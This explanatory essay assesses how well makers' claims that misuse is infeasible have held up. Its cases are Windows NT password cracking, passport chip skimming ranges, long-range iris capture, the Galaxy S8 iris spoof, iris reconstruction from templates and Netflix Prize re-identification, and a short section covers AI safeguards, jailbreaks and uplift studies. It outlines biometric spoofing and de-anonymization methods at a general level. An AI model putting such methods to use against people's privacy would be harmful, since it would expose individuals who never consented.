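# How well developers' claims that misuse is technically infeasible have held up

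## What an infeasibility claim says and how to judge it

An infeasibility claim is a public statement by a technology's maker or promoter that a particular misuse is impossible, is impractical, or gets no meaningful help from the product. Companies usually make such claims in response to a worry, such as that a stranger could copy someone's fingerprint, trace an anonymous medical record to a patient, or get an AI model to help with a weapon. Customers buy the product, officials don't intervene, and engineers put off repairs because of these claims, so it matters whether they are right. How often they have been right depends a good deal on exactly what the company claimed.

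### The L0pht and the "theoretical" flaw

*A disaster foretold* (Timberg, 2015) describes the L0pht, a group of hackers in 1990s Boston who looked for weaknesses in commercial software. Their website once carried a line they attributed to Microsoft, "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", followed by their reply, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992." In the usual telling, Microsoft dismissed a flaw and the L0pht responded with a program that exploited it.

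The details are hard to establish. In OSVDB's 2017 post *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!*, the security blogger Jericho pieced the story together from old web pages and the members' conflicting recollections. Jericho had first remembered the flaw as one in Sendmail, a mail program. One member, Weld Pond, thought it was in Windows' remote log-in system, while another, Space Rogue, thought of how Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for business networks, handled passwords. Weld Pond dated the slogan to about 1995. Mudge, the group's best-known member, tied it to a magazine article about a program that the group first posted in 1997. The post doesn't name a Microsoft spokesperson or an original publication for the quotation, and the flaw remains unidentified.

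Press reports from the time are more reliable. *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997) covered the release of L0phtCrack, a program that recovered users' passwords from Windows NT. Mike Nash, Microsoft's director of marketing for Windows NT Server, replied that an attacker would first need an administrator's password, and that hard-to-guess passwords would defeat the attack anyway. Mudge said the next version would not need an administrator's password. Nash called that "a pretty significant claim that's unsubstantiated".

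It stayed unsubstantiated for about three months. In July 1997, Mudge announced a version that worked on log-ins as they crossed the network. The announcement, *Windows NT rantings from the L0pht*, went to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws. In it, Mudge also mocked a Windows magazine for estimating that breaking the passwords would take about 5,000 years. Mudge had already told Lange that an ordinary desktop computer needed three days.

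### Four kinds of claim

A company that calls an attack "theoretical" may mean that it cannot happen or that it is too much trouble to carry out, and the two claims call for different evidence. L0pht's original slogan answered the second claim, while the version on its present website, "Making the theoretical possible", answers the first. *security problem excuse BINGO*, a joke card on the cryptographer Matt Blaze's website, collects companies' stock replies to security problems. Its squares include "It's probably impractical" and "Our proprietary encryption algorithms prevent that", which also call for different evidence.

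Suppose a company sells a countertop machine that copies house keys, and a journalist asks whether a burglar could use it to make a key from a photograph. The company might give any of four answers.

- **Impossible:** "The machine can't do that." One working key from one photograph proves this wrong, whoever made it and however long it took.
- **Impractical:** "It would take an expert a month." A working key is no longer enough. The critic has to attack the month or the expert, for instance by having an ordinary customer make a key in an afternoon. Had the company said only "very difficult", nobody could say what would count as a refutation.
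- **Protected:** "Our software blocks it." Here the critic must get a key out of the machine with the block switched on. A single success refutes "blocks it". If the company said "blocks nearly all attempts", somebody has to make a lot of attempts and count.
- **Adds nothing:** "Any locksmith would do the same job." Catching a burglar with the machine proves little, because the burglar might have managed without it. The test is a comparison. Give the machine to some people, leave others with locksmiths and hardware shops, and see how many in each group end up with a working key.

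Real replies tend to mix these defences. In June 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published five weaknesses in Microsoft's software for private connections over the internet. *Windows NT Security Under Fire* (Oakes, 1998) reports Microsoft's reply that they were theoretical, already known, or dealt with by recent updates. Any of these may be a fair answer to a given flaw, but a reader can't check the reply without knowing which answer applies to which flaw, and a flaw that needed an update was presumably more than theoretical.

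### What a demonstration proves

In a demonstration, researchers show that a misuse is possible. Misuse in the wild is documented harmful use by actors outside research. People who argue about infeasibility claims often confuse the two. Critics present a laboratory result as if the harm had already happened, and companies treat the lack of known victims as if it refuted the laboratory result.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016), then at Microsoft Research, explains most clearly why they differ. A single successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep a person safe. But nothing can refute the claim that a person without the measure will come to harm, unless the claim includes a date, because the harm could still come later. For fifteen years, Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer without incident. Plenty of people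 could have shown that such a password can be guessed, but he would have learned very little from that about whether anyone would try.

A demonstration therefore refutes the claim that misuse is impossible, but not the claim that it is unlikely. It may weaken the second claim, particularly if the researchers needed few resources, but how often misuse happens depends on attackers' motives and alternatives as well as their abilities. Herley aimed the paper at security experts who insist that a precaution is necessary, but its argument applies equally to critics of a product. Joe Grand, a L0pht member, told Timberg the group always assumed that if they knew of a flaw, others probably knew too and were exploiting it. That may well have been true, but no evidence could have shown the assumption, as stated, to be false.

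The US government draws the same line for software flaws. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Security research does not count, and neither does a proof of concept, meaning code that shows the flaw is usable. CISA accepts that publishing such code can make attacks more likely, but does not treat it as evidence that an attack has happened or will happen. Failed attempts do count, even against a decoy machine, so the test is whether real attackers are trying to use the flaw, which is slightly different from whether anyone was harmed.

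Misuse is hard to count even once it is defined. jericho.blog's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts* (2024) points out that the evidence behind "known" ranges from rigorous proof to something weaker, and that nobody has a simple answer to how many published flaws attackers use. Criminals as well as journalists read the L0pht's alerts, and Timberg concludes that there is no way to know how many break-ins the alerts helped along. iTnews' *Why we need hackers* reports that government networks downloaded L0phtCrack hundreds of thousands of times, but many administrators wanted it to test their own users' passwords, so the downloads don't measure harm.

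### Five things to record

To judge a claim fairly, readers need to know its exact wording and date, who made it and their interest in it, the threat model, what anyone later demonstrated, and whether real-world misuse followed.

Besides the wording of a claim, it matters who said it and when. In Oakes's article, "theoretical" is the reporter's paraphrase. Microsoft's Karan Khanna is quoted as saying that an attacker would intercept only a "stream of gobbledygook" without first cracking the encryption, which is a narrower claim and easier to test. The date matters because some claims are only about the present. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, which sets out a standard industry scale, rates a flaw "unproven" when no attack code is yet available or the method is entirely theoretical. That rating can be correct one day and outdated the next.

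Companies have a clear interest in playing down flaws. Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues that flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the maker, so makers treat them as a public relations problem. He says companies called flaws "theoretical" while researchers withheld the details, then rushed out a fix once somebody wrote an attack. Billy Brackenridge, a former Microsoft program manager, told Timberg that in the 1990s employees whose features missed the release got no stock. The critics had financial interests too. Schneier ran a security consultancy, and the L0pht charged $50 for L0phtCrack and later $500. An interest on either side is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

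A threat model is a set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what they know, own and can reach. Most infeasibility claims rest on one, often unstated, and a wrong assumption in it is the most common reason an honest claim fails. Nash assumed that the attacker had no administrator's password and faced a careful network manager. Philip Eskelin, a Windows specialist whom Lange interviewed, objected that an attacker had several other ways to get the same access. Another common assumption concerns the attacker's money. In Fisher (2018), *‘Microsoft Was Freaking Out’*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris recalls that government officials used to think the price of equipment kept most attackers from finding flaws. She says they revised their threat model after visiting the L0pht and seeing what a few people had built from other people's rubbish.

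Later research has to address the specific claim the developer made. A demonstration against an older version of a product is weak evidence about the current one. Schneier admitted to Oakes that he had not known of some of Microsoft's updates when he ran his tests. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows NT security, thought the recent fixes might invalidate some of the findings, or might not work. The entry for misuse in the wild will often have to be "none known", which does not rule out misuse that went undetected or unreported.

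### Four verdicts

Once those five things are written down, a claim can get one of four verdicts, and the Windows NT dispute has an example of each.

A claim was **wrong when made** if the misuse was already feasible with means that existed at the time, under the conditions the speaker set, whether or not the speaker knew it. The magazine's 5,000-year figure was wrong in this sense, at least for the networks that most businesses had. It may have been defensible for the newer of the two forms in which Windows NT stored passwords. But Mudge complained that any network with Windows 95 machines still had to use the older, much weaker form, and few businesses had networks without them.

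A claim was **overtaken later** if it was true when made and something then changed, such as a new technique, cheaper computing or more data to compare. Nash's "unsubstantiated" fits this category because in April 1997 nobody outside the L0pht had seen the evidence. The weakness had been in Windows all along, so if Nash had said "impossible", the claim would have belonged in a harsher category.

A claim **held within its stated limits** if nobody has shown the misuse under the conditions the speaker named. Nash also said that the tools then in circulation needed an administrator's password, which was correct for the first version of L0phtCrack, though Eskelin's objection casts doubt on how reassuring this was. The verdict is always provisional because, as Herley argues, no number of years without misuse can prove that it is impossible.

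The rest are **unresolved**, because the wording is too vague to test or the evidence is missing or disputed. Khanna's "gobbledygook" claim was unresolved in June 1998, when nobody had yet established whether the new fixes worked. The most famous claim, Microsoft's description of a flaw as "completely theoretical", is also unresolved because we don't know which flaw it meant. Most of the surviving stories are ones in which the company was proved wrong, so we can infer little from them about how often that happens.

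### The same claims about AI models

AI laboratories repeatedly write that protections stop the misuse of their models and that the models add little to what people already have. These are two of the four answers about the key-copying machine.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful help anyway, like the key cut despite the block in the example above.

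Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, compares it to adding rungs to a ladder that a person has already partly built. A novice, a trained expert and a state laboratory start at different heights, so the same model can help one of them a great deal and another hardly at all. Uplift depends just as much on the task. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and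 carrying one out are different tasks. Herley's warning also applies to the trial, which may have been too small to detect a difference.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. CSIS notes that results vary substantially with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. Readers therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the testers didn't try very hard.

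A self-assessment is a laboratory's own judgement of how dangerous its model is, based on tests that it ran or commissioned. Microsoft offered one in 1997, when Nash defended Windows NT by saying that more than 100,000 people had tried version 4.0 before release. But people who try a product are not necessarily trying to break it. The following summer, Khanna told Oakes that Microsoft had a team attacking the next version before it shipped.

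## Claims that biometrics cannot be read from afar, copied or reconstructed

A biometric system recognises people by a part of the body, such as the face, a fingertip or the iris (the coloured ring around the pupil). Theft is a bigger problem than with most other credentials because, as the digital rights group EFF pointed out in 2012, a government can replace a stolen social security number but not an eye. Companies and governments that promote the technology have therefore tried to reassure people that strangers can't read the data from a distance, make a copy good enough to fool a sensor, or rebuild an eye or a finger from the code a system stores.

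### The ten-centimetre passport

In 2005 the US State Department was preparing to put a radio chip in every new passport. Vaas (2005) reports in *Privacy Experts Scoff at Governments Plans to Secure E-Passports* that the chip would hold a name, a date and place of birth, a digital photograph and a template for face recognition. Privacy groups worried that a thief with a reader in a briefcase could collect all this from passing travellers. State Department officials gave the reading range as four inches, or ten centimetres. Randy Vanderhoof, who ran the Smart Card Alliance, a trade group, gives the same figure in Route Fifty's *State bolsters passport security* and dismisses the critics' statements as "inaccurate". He argued that a stranger with a stronger antenna could find out only that a passport was somewhere in the room.

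People in this dispute often meant different things when they quoted a distance. *Detecting* a chip means learning that it is there. *Reading* it means powering it up and getting its contents, which engineers call skimming when the owner hasn't agreed to it. *Overhearing* it, or eavesdropping, means listening in while an official reader at a border desk reads it. The chip has no battery, so anyone who wants to read it must supply the energy as well as catch the reply, while an eavesdropper only has to catch the reply. A chip that can be read only from close up may therefore be overheard from much farther away, so a quoted distance is of little use unless it is clear which of the three it refers to.

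Vanderhoof called ten centimetres a "prescribed range", meaning the distance at which a standard reader is supposed to work, but a thief doesn't have to use a standard reader. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) acquired a reader and tried it on tags built to the standard that the State Department meant to follow. The tags, which were not actual passports, responded from at least a metre away, ten times the official figure, according to the ACLU (2005). InformationWeek's *E-Passport Makers Hail U.S. Retreat* reports that in the same week of April 2005, a State Department official acknowledged for the first time that the information on a passport chip could be read from beyond ten centimetres.

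The longest reported distance came from an industry executive, Neville Pattinson of the smart-card maker Axalto. He described a trial held the previous summer by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. He said the testers obtained "an exact copy of digitally signed private data" from a chip 30 feet (about nine metres) away. InformationWeek doesn't report whether they read the chip themselves or intercepted its exchange with another reader. The government denied the 30-foot figure but kept the results secret, and the ACLU filed a freedom-of-information request to get them. Vaas treated the figure as proven. Barry Steinhardt, who ran the ACLU's technology programme, was more careful, although a long range suited the ACLU's case. He said it was "hard to know what to believe".

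The State Department changed the design. Frank Moss, the official in charge of passports, promised not to issue the new booklets to the public until the department had dealt with skimming, and the launch slipped from spring to August. The department settled on a metal layer in the cover, which blocks radio waves while the booklet is shut, and moved towards adding a lock called Basic Access Control to the chip. An officer has to open the passport and scan the printed lines inside to get the code that unlocks the chip. The chip and the reader then encrypt what they send each other. The lock deals with skimming and eavesdropping, but it removes most of the convenience of a contactless chip. Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Vaas why the government wanted a contactless chip at all.

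The changes did less to prevent detection. Schneier told Vaas that, on the design then under discussion, the chip would still broadcast a unique number, so somebody could follow a passport around without learning whose it was. Moss had said the shield would work while the booklet was "closed or mostly closed", but Lewan (2009), in *Special alloy sleeves urged to block hackers?*, reports experiments in which a passport began to transmit some data once it was open half an inch. In 2006 the security company Flexilis demonstrated a possible danger of detection by staging a test in which a partly opened passport, carried by a dummy, set off an explosive as it came near. The State Department told Lewan it had made no changes to the passport in response.

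Lewan also found a much bolder claim about the protective sleeve that comes with some American driving licences for border crossings. The licences carry a chip of a type designed to be read from up to 30 feet away, but Gigi Zenk, a spokeswoman for Washington state's licensing department, said the sleeve "ensures that nothing can scan it at all". The year before, researchers at the University of Washington and RSA Laboratories had read the licence from half a yard away through a sleeve in perfect condition. The State Department, which issued a similar card, argued instead that hackers wouldn't find any practical use for the data, a claim about motive that distance tests can't settle.

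### Recognising an iris across a room

Early iris scanners needed a cooperative subject, so people were unlikely to be scanned without noticing. Scientific American's *Security on the (Eye)Ball* describes a handheld LG device that had to be within about 25 centimetres of the eye and an AOptix machine with a range of two metres. Guards at military bases sometimes had to lay down their weapons to take a scan.

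Iris ID, which sells scanners, was still using consent as a selling point in 2023. In Security Today's *Iris Recognition Delivers Superior Identity Authentication While Protecting Personal Privacy*, its vice president Mohammed Murad writes that "User consent is required" both to enrol people and to identify them. This is one company's statement and shouldn't be taken as the whole industry's view. Murad may have meant that the law requires consent, that Iris ID's own scanners don't work without cooperation, or that nobody can capture an iris from an unwilling person. The article could suggest the last and broadest meaning, because it contrasts irises with faces, which anyone can match against driving-licence databases and social media.

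Laboratory results count against the broadest reading of the claim that biometrics cannot be read from afar. In *Iris Recognition at a Distance*, Fancourt, Bogoni and colleagues used a telescope and an infrared camera to photograph the irises of 250 people from up to ten metres away. Performance did not fall with distance, and fell only slightly with the angle of view, with glasses and after a month's delay. *Unconstrained Biometric Recognition* (2020), a summary of one laboratory's work, describes attempts to recognise people from four to eight metres away as they walked, in ordinary visible light. It notes that such a system could, at least in theory, work without the subject's knowledge.

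Carnegie Mellon University went a little further. The US Department of Defense gave Marios Savvides and his team there $1.5 million to build a scanner with a range of eight to twelve metres, and by 2015 they had one that worked at up to twelve metres (40 feet), according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie Mellon researchers developing long range iris recognition solution*. In a video of a mock traffic stop, it identified a driver from the reflection of an eye in the car's side mirror. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that capture needs cooperation, because a driver in a traffic stop isn't holding still for a scanner. But the demonstration was staged, and Biometric Update gives no error rates.

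Physics limits how much further anyone can go. Matey, Quinn and Grother (2022), in *Forensic Iris*, a NIST review, give the constraint as

D = λR / Δx

where D is the width of the lens, λ the wavelength of the light, R the distance to the eye and Δx the smallest detail the camera has to make out. They take near-infrared light of about 0.8 microns and details of 100 microns, which is half the resolution recommended for enrolling somebody. The lens must then be at least 0.8% as wide as the distance. That comes to about 10 centimetres at Carnegie Mellon's 12 metres, and 24 centimetres at 30 metres. A phone lens 5 millimetres wide would reach its limit at about 60 centimetres.

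The longest range Matey and colleagues found in the literature was 30 metres, achieved at the US Naval Academy with a telescope 20 centimetres across. Its images had a resolution slightly coarser than 100 microns, as the formula predicts. The method also needs a steady camera and calm air. As of 2022, they knew of long-range laboratory demonstrations but no practical system, and they concluded that a hand-held device was unlikely to be useful at tens of metres. A vendor's promise to that effect would have been sound, and much easier to check than a promise about consent.

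An iris can also be read without a long-range scanner if a good enough photograph already exists. In 2006 John Daugman, the Cambridge professor who invented the first iris recognition algorithm, wrote that irises had limited value in criminal investigations, partly because people don't leave them behind at crime scenes. Matey and colleagues think he was right at the time but that high-resolution cameras have since changed this. They ran iris recognition on internet images that weren't taken for that purpose and found that the iris texture was often clear enough to match. Ordinary photographs work badly for very dark eyes, because the pigment hides the texture in visible light, and more than 70% of the world's eyes are brown.

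### Recognising a whole person from 300 metres

The US government has put more effort into methods that don't use the iris. IARPA's *BRIAR*, a programme sheet from the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes a 48-month effort, begun in November 2021, to develop software that recognises people by face, body shape and gait from 300 metres or more, or from watchtowers and drones looking down at 20 degrees or steeper. The listed uses include counterterrorism and border security. People at a border 300 metres from a camera have no practical way to refuse, so even a true claim about the limits of iris recognition would do little to protect them.

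BRIAR researchers Jager, Cornett and colleagues (2025) write in *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* that recognition technology "still suffers greatly" at extreme distances and from cameras on buildings or drones, though their abstract gives no error rate. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls identification from aerial footage "very challenging, even for humans".

The tests are also easier than real surveillance in some ways. Jager and colleagues have assembled more than 475,000 images and 3,450 hours of video of 1,760 volunteers, some of it taken from 1,000 metres away. In the field recordings, each person stood or walked in a marked 10-by-10-metre square while the cameras pointed at it. The team also took passport-style photographs indoors, so the software has good pictures to compare with. A city has far more than 1,760 people, and most never posed for the operator.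 On the other hand, the recordings include snow, air turbulence, changes of clothes and a mock street where people bought snacks with fake money, so they are much harder than the usual laboratory set.

Identifying someone from afar depends heavily on whether the camera can see their face. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which tests a system on the BRIAR recordings, has separate trials for footage with a usable face and footage without one, where the software has to rely on body shape and gait or on a mixture of face, body shape and gait. A claim that somebody "can be identified at 300 metres" covers both cases, though they are not equally difficult. Cameras plainly do capture people at these distances, so the question is mostly how accurately the software can identify them.

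### Copying an iris or a fingerprint

Samsung put an iris scanner in its Galaxy S8 phone in 2017. Owners could unlock the phone and approve payments by looking at it. In an article that March, Samsung (2017) called iris patterns "almost impossible to replicate". The company's website made a stronger claim, "virtually impossible to replicate", which Brant (2017) quoted on 25 May in *Selfies Could Fool the Galaxy S8’s Iris Scanner*.

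The Chaos Computer Club (2017), a German hackers' association, had already announced on 23 May that its members had unlocked an S8 by fooling the scanner with a dummy eye made from a photograph of the owner. A good digital camera could take a suitable photograph from up to five metres away, and the phone was by far their largest expense. The club conceded that the scanner might be just about good enough against complete strangers, but objected that anyone with a photograph of the owner could easily unlock the phone.

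The dummy only had to fool one sensor, so it didn't need to reproduce an iris closely enough to fool an optician. Samsung's sentence conflated the complexity of the eye, which is real, with the difficulty of deceiving the phone, which turned out to be much lower.

Samsung then changed its argument from "impossible" to "impractical", in the terms used for the key-copying machine. A spokesperson told The Korea Herald that the attack was "unrealistic", SamMobile reports. According to a longer quotation in BGR, the attacker would need a kind of infrared camera no longer sold, a photograph of the owner's iris, and the owner's phone. Samsung told another outlet that the result depended on "a rare combination of circumstances", according to Identity Week.

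Samsung's reply was partly reasonable. Stealing a phone and photographing its owner is harder than guessing a bad password, and neither the club nor Samsung pointed to a real victim. But the point about the camera is doubtful, since the club described ordinary consumer equipment. Whether the rest of the reply holds depends on the attacker, which Samsung didn't specify. A pickpocket would find it hard to get a close photograph of the owner, but a jealous partner or a colleague may be in the same room as the phone and its owner every day.

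A Samsung support page for the larger S8, *How to register Iris for Iris recognition on lock screen*, still uses the original wording, "virtually impossible to replicate". The page is marked as updated in October 2020, more than three years after the demonstration.

In December 2014 Jan Krissler, who goes by the name Starbug, told the same club's annual conference that he had copied the thumbprint of Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister. DW's *Hackers have minister's fingerprint* (2014) reports that he used several close-range photographs and commercially available software, and didn't need anything she had touched. Krissler had obtained the fingerprint of another minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, in 2008.

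This undermines the common assumption that a thief can copy a fingerprint only from something the person has touched, such as a glass or a door handle. It is weaker evidence about break-ins, because DW doesn't report that Krissler tried the print on any of von der Leyen's devices, and a minister who appears before press cameras is easier to photograph than most people. No company's promise was at stake, so the case has no verdict. It is useful here mainly for its date, because Krissler's talk also covered iris scanners and came more than two years before Samsung launched the S8.

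### Rebuilding an iris from its code

Most iris systems photograph the iris and store a description of its texture, a string of roughly 5,000 ones and zeros, rather than the picture itself. The system compares this string, called a biometric template, with a fresh scan each time the person comes back. Companies presented templates as a privacy protection, arguing that a thief who stole the database would get only meaningless numbers. BI2 Technologies, an FBI contractor that was building a database of iris scans, stated on its website that templates "cannot be reconstructed, decrypted, reverse-engineered or otherwise manipulated to reveal a person's identity", as EFF reported in July 2012.

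Many researchers also believed that an iris could not be reconstructed from its code, because the code discards much of the information in the photograph. Javier Galbally, then at the Autonomous University of Madrid, presented contrary results at the Black Hat security conference that month. In the full study, *Iris Image Reconstruction from Binary Templates* (2013), Galbally, Ross and colleagues took the codes of 420 irises, produced five artificial images from each, and submitted them to VeriEye, a commercial matching program which they had not used to make the images.

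The images did not look much like the original irises, but a matching program compares codes, and the codes were very similar. The table shows the share of attempts that VeriEye accepted, with rows ordered from a lenient setting to an extremely strict one. A stricter setting accepts strangers by mistake less often.

| Strangers accepted by mistake | One image, against the original photograph | One image, against another photograph of the same eye | Any of five images, against the original | Any of five images, against another photograph |
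|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.2% | 66.7% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| 0.05% | 79.2% | 63.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| 0.01% | 77.3% | 60.9% | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| 0.0001% | 69.0% | 49.1% | 92.8% | 82.8% |

Galbally and colleagues regard 0.01% as the setting for a high-security site. At that setting, attacks with a single image succeeded more than half the time, and attacks with five succeeded nearly every time. The figures for "another photograph" are more informative, because a real system compares the person being checked with whichever picture it happened to take. VeriEye failed to process 1.4% of the genuine photographs, so no attack could have succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

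Press reports gave a confusing range of success rates. CNNMoney (2012) reported 87%, which is probably the average over all the kinds of test at the lenient setting (86.7% in the published paper). EFF reported "50 percent or higher", and Arun Ross, who co-wrote the paper, spoke of 80%. Each figure may fairly summarise some part of the data, but none means much without the setting and the number of tries.

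People were harder to fool than the program. The team put a smoothed version of the images inside pictures of real eyes, mixed the results with genuine pictures and asked volunteers to tell them apart at a glance. Twenty-five people with no special knowledge were wrong 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and fifteen iris researchers were wrong 8% of the time.

The industry objected that the attack had been tested only in software. In SecureIDNews' *Researchers target iris templates* (2012), Joseph Pritikin of AOptix correctly points out that nobody had shown a fake iris to a real scanner, broken any encryption or got past a check for a living eye. Ross told SecureIDNews that his team had attacked software and never used a scanner, which conflicts with EFF's account that the researchers printed out images and tricked scanning systems with them. Ross also conceded that most commercial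 systems would lock a user out after two or three failed attempts, and that his team's approach needed many more.

Daugman had more reason than anyone to defend the technology, but M2SYS's *Black Hat Iris Biometrics Attacks Don’t Tell The Whole Story*, a post by a company that sells biometric systems, quotes him as calling the weakness "a known vulnerability for all biometrics". He noted that the researchers had the template and could also turn new images into templates as often as they liked. An attacker with neither the template nor that ability could not have carried out the attack. He concluded that operators should keep templates encrypted.

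That is good advice, and it defends iris recognition as a whole fairly well, but it does not defend BI2. If experts already knew that a usable image could be recovered from a template, then "cannot be reconstructed" was not a fair description of templates, and the protection came from keeping them secret. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the M2SYS post, saying that advocates of biometrics had gone from more or less denying that reverse engineering was possible to maintaining that it didn't matter.

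M2SYS added that a good modern system would have detected an artificial eye. The scanner in the Galaxy S8, a phone on sale to millions of people, later failed to detect one, although the club made that dummy eye from a photograph rather than a stored code.

Researchers have since come to accept Galbally's view. In their survey *Reversing the Irreversible*, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally (2024) write that the early belief in irreversible templates "has been proven wrong", and call it an accepted fact that an unprotected template can yield a matching sample. Both worked on the 2013 study, so they are not neutral, but Daugman had conceded the main point in 2012.

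The claim appears again in the 2023 article on consent, where Murad writes that "Encrypted iris recognition templates cannot be re-engineered, or reconstituted". This is narrower than BI2's promise because it covers only encrypted templates. Galbally's team worked from unencrypted templates, and a thief without the key can't get those from encrypted ones, so the 2013 results don't contradict Murad. They do mean that the protection depends entirely on the key, and a customer could easily conclude from the article that the template itself was safe.

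### A verdict on each claim

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A reader can't get data from a passport chip beyond 10 cm (State Department and Smart Card Alliance, 2005) | Wrong when made |
| Testers copied a chip's data from 30 feet (Pattinson, 2005) | Unresolved |
| A shield prevents reading while the passport is "closed or mostly closed" (Moss, 2005) | Held for a closed passport, wrong for a slightly open one |
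| Nothing can scan a licence in its sleeve (Washington state, 2009) | Wrong when made |
| People don't leave iris patterns at crime scenes (Daugman, 2006) | Overtaken later |
| A hand-held device is unlikely to recognise irises at tens of metres (Matey and colleagues, 2022) | Held within its stated limits |
| Iris recognition requires the user's consent (Iris ID, 2023) | Unresolved |
| Irises are "virtually impossible to replicate" (Samsung, 2017) | Wrong when made |
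| Copying an iris is "unrealistic" in everyday life (Samsung, 2017) | Unresolved |
| Templates "cannot be reconstructed" (BI2 Technologies, by 2012) | Wrong when made |
| Encrypted templates cannot be reconstructed (Iris ID, 2023) | Held within its stated limits |

Some of these are close calls. BI2's sentence covered biometric templates in general, and researchers had been rebuilding fingerprints from templates for years when BI2 wrote it. Ross's group had published a paper on it in 2007. BI2 could still argue that "overtaken later" would be fairer, because nobody had publicly rebuilt an iris when it wrote its website.

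Iris ID's statement about consent could be about the company's own products or about irises in general, and the wording doesn't make clear which. It may well be true of the products, which use mirrors and voice prompts to help a willing person line up with the camera. As a statement about irises in general, it was wrong by 2023.

Samsung's claim that such an attack is "unrealistic" remains unresolved because it is about how often the attack happens, and nobody seems to have counted how many owners lost a phone to someone who already had a good photograph of them.

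## Claims that data without names cannot be traced to people

Hospitals, governments and internet companies sometimes publish records for researchers to study, after replacing each name with a random number. They usually assure the people in the records that nobody can tell which record is theirs. BI2's promise about iris templates was much the same, because it also relied on a code being meaningless to anyone who obtained it.

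Re-identification means linking a nameless record to the person it describes. It nearly always requires auxiliary information, which is anything someone already knows about a person and can compare with the records, such as a birthday or a film they enjoyed. A publisher who says that data is anonymous is therefore partly making a claim about what other people know, which the publisher can't control and often can't guess.

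### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had made between December 1999 and December 2005. Each record included the film, a score from one to five, the date, and a number in place of the subscriber's name.

Netflix said on the contest website that the data included nothing private. Even if you knew all your own ratings and their dates, it wrote, "you probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data". Its reasons were that it had removed all identifying information, released only a small sample, and perturbed the data, or deliberately changed some entries. It added that since you know your own ratings, "that really isn't a privacy problem is it?"

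Someone who knows a few of the films you watched, such as a colleague who heard you discuss them over lunch, could use them to find your record even without your name on it, and then read what else you watched and what you thought of it.

In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov, then at the University of Texas, measured how much such a colleague would need to know. They picked subscribers at random from the published data, gave a program a few of each one's ratings, often with errors added, and checked whether it could pick out the right record.

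| What the searcher knows about a subscriber | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, all for films outside the 500 most rated, with no dates | 84% |

Netflix's first reason was correct in that the data had no names or addresses, but a viewing history can identify a person about as well as a name if nobody else has a similar one. For most subscribers, nobody else in the data had a list of films that scored above 0.5 for similarity to theirs on the researchers' scale of 0 to 1.

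The second reason, the sample, is better than it looks. People whom Netflix left out were completely safe from this release. A sample might also protect the people in it by creating doubt, because an apparent match could be a stranger with similar tastes while the real person's record was left out. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by running the program twice for each subscriber, first on the full release and then with that subscriber's record deleted. The correct result was to find the record the first time and report it missing the second. Given enough ratings, the program usually got both right, so there was much less doubt than Netflix suggested.

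To check the third reason, the researchers asked acquaintances for their real rating histories and found two of these people in the data. One had at most 1 altered rating out of 306, and the other at most 5 out of 229. The researchers couldn't tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted. But Netflix couldn't have changed much without ruining the data for the contest, which depended on real connections between people's tastes.

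### Why a few films are enough

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. To single out one of 480,189 records, a searcher needs

log₂(480,189) ≈ 18.9 bits

or about 19 well-chosen questions. A fact that is true of a share *p* of the subscribers supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits. If half of all subscribers rated a film, knowing that you rated it is worth one bit. If only one in a thousand did, it is worth about ten, and two unrelated films of that kind would be enough on their own.

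Most films are more popular than that, but the score and the date also help. If one subscriber in 20 rated a certain film, knowing that someone rated it gives 4.3 bits. The score could add up to 2.3 bits if all five scores were equally common. The data cover about 2,190 days, so knowing the date to within three days, a seven-day window, could add another 8.3 bits. The total is about 15 bits for one film and 30 for two, and the searcher needs only 19.

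This estimate is generous. Ratings cluster around certain times and scores, and people who like one film tend to like others of the same sort, so the searcher learns less from the second film than from the first. That fits the result for two ratings, which singled out 68% of records. For the other 32%, the searcher was still about three bits short, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely people.

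This can work even on people without unusual tastes. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular, and 80% had rated at least ten. In their 2019 retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, they note that the basic idea is at least 60 years old and that 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone in the world.

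### How many people the researchers identified

The 99% figure is the chance that somebody who already knows eight of a subscriber's ratings can find that subscriber's record. It doesn't measure how many subscribers have an acquaintance who knows that much, or how likely such an acquaintance is to look.

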